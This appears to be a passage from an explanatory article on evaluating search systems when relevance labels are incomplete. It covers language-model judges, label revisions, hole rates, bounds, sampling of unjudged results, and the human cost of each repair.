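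When a system returns unlabelled documents, three language-model judges sort them and the gold documents into "required", "valid" (relevant but not necessary) and "invalid". A new document becomes gold only if a majority calls it required, and an existing gold document loses its label only if a majority calls it invalid. If any judge's verdicts match the original gold set, the original labels stay. When the required documents do change, the program rewrites the gold answer to match. New documents judged valid stay out of the gold set but don't count against the system, which prevents some false negatives without adding labels.

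These rules keep the labels stable but leave some errors in place. Voting doesn't remove errors that all three judges share. The corrections, like pooled judgements, favour the kinds of system that have taken part.

### Scores from different label versions

Changing the labels changes every score, even when the systems stay the same. Sakai, Kando and colleagues (2009) observed this at NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC. Their first set of labels covered the pooled systems' top 30 results for every query and went deeper for some. The second covered the top 100 for every query. The two sets gave mostly similar results, but some systems changed rank and some differences between systems gained or lost statistical significance.

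*The tale of two MS MARCO* documents a similar problem with the corpus. Some researchers used an unofficial copy of MS MARCO that adds page titles to passages. The same type of dense retriever had an MRR@10 of .338 on the official corpus and .353 on the copy, a gap about as large as the improvement between two published methods. On the TREC 2020 queries, the version with titles scored .04 lower in nDCG@10. Anyone comparing scores across the two corpora could easily mistake the difference for progress.

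Sun and colleagues keep the scores on their public leaderboard comparable by scoring every system against the labels of the initial release and saving corrections for later versions. Their separate mode for comparing two systems does update the labels, using the documents that both systems returned. Scores from a test of systems A and B therefore can't be compared with scores from a test of A and C.

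When new labels come out, researchers have to rescore the older systems, which is only possible if someone kept those systems' ranked lists. Fröbe and colleagues had to drop the retriever DPR from their TREC-COVID test because nobody had stored the original lists, and their rerun gave substantially different scores. Rescoring can also favor the new system. If a judge is too generous to its results, the extra labels raise its nDCG and enlarge the ideal list, which lowers the other systems' scores.

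### What to report beside a score

Few researchers have adopted the metrics designed for missing labels. MacAvaney and Soldaini found that none of the TREC 2021 tracks used one as an official measure, and that reporting the share of judged results (one minus the hole rate) beside an ordinary score had become more popular.

*NeuCLIRBench*, a test of search in several languages, asks users to report the hole rate, the share of results nobody has judged, for the top 20 results. In English, the retriever PLAID-X scored .388 and JinaV3 scored .398, but assessors had judged only 77% of PLAID-X's top results, compared with 94% of JinaV3's. A few relevant documents among the unjudged ones could put PLAID-X ahead. Another system scored .044 when it searched Persian documents with English queries, and only 16% of its results were judged. That system depends on queries and documents sharing words, so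 most of its unjudged results were probably irrelevant. The hole rate shows where a score is uncertain but not in which direction.

A lower and an upper bound show how large the error could be. For precision, the gap between them equals the hole rate. Suppose two systems each return ten results for each of 500 queries. For the last two columns of the table, judges check a random sample of 100 unjudged results from each system without knowing which system returned them.

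| System | Precision@10, unjudged as irrelevant | Hole@10 | Upper bound | Sampled results accepted | Estimated precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | 5% | .55 | 40 of 100 | .52 ± .005 |
| B | .45 | 25% | .70 | 60 of 100 | .60 ± .02 |

A has the higher standard score, but the bounds show that the existing labels aren't enough to determine which system is better. When judges check a sample of the unjudged results, B comes out ahead by about .08. Each system's estimate is its standard score plus its hole rate (the share of its results that are unjudged) times the share of sampled results that judges accept. This is the same idea as the manual check for plain accuracy. The margins of error are small because judges only have to resolve the unjudged part of each list, but these margins don't account for judge disagreement or the choice of queries.

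### The cost for 500 queries

The next table compares the human work for the same two systems. The times assume 15 seconds per passage, about the pace of MS MARCO's annotators, who spent an average of 2.5 minutes reading up to ten passages and writing an answer.

| Repair | Human judgements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| bpref, condensed lists or bootstrapped nDCG | 0 | None |
| Hole rates and bounds | 0 | None |
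| Blind check of 100 unjudged results per system | 200 | 50 minutes |
| Comparing each system's top passage with the gold passage | Up to 1,000 pairs | 8 hours |
| Judging every unjudged result in both top tens | Up to 1,500 | 6 hours |
| New labels by the TREC 2022 method | At least 75,000 | 310 hours |
| infAP, with a tenth of a pool as deep as TREC-8's | About 87,000 | 360 hours |

If three model judges assessed every top-ten result, as in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, they would produce up to 30,000 verdicts for the two systems. The judging would take no human time, but people would still have to check a sample of the verdicts.

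The blind check takes by far the least work of any way to learn something new about the unjudged results, but it is less precise when labels are sparse. If 90% of a system's results are unjudged, as can happen on a benchmark with one label per query, 100 judgements give a margin of about .09 instead of .02. Matching the smaller margin would take about 2,000 judgements per system. Judging every unjudged result in the top tens would take about 4,500 per system, or fewer if the systems return some of the same results. That is still far less work than building a new label set, but the labels would cover only what these two systems found.
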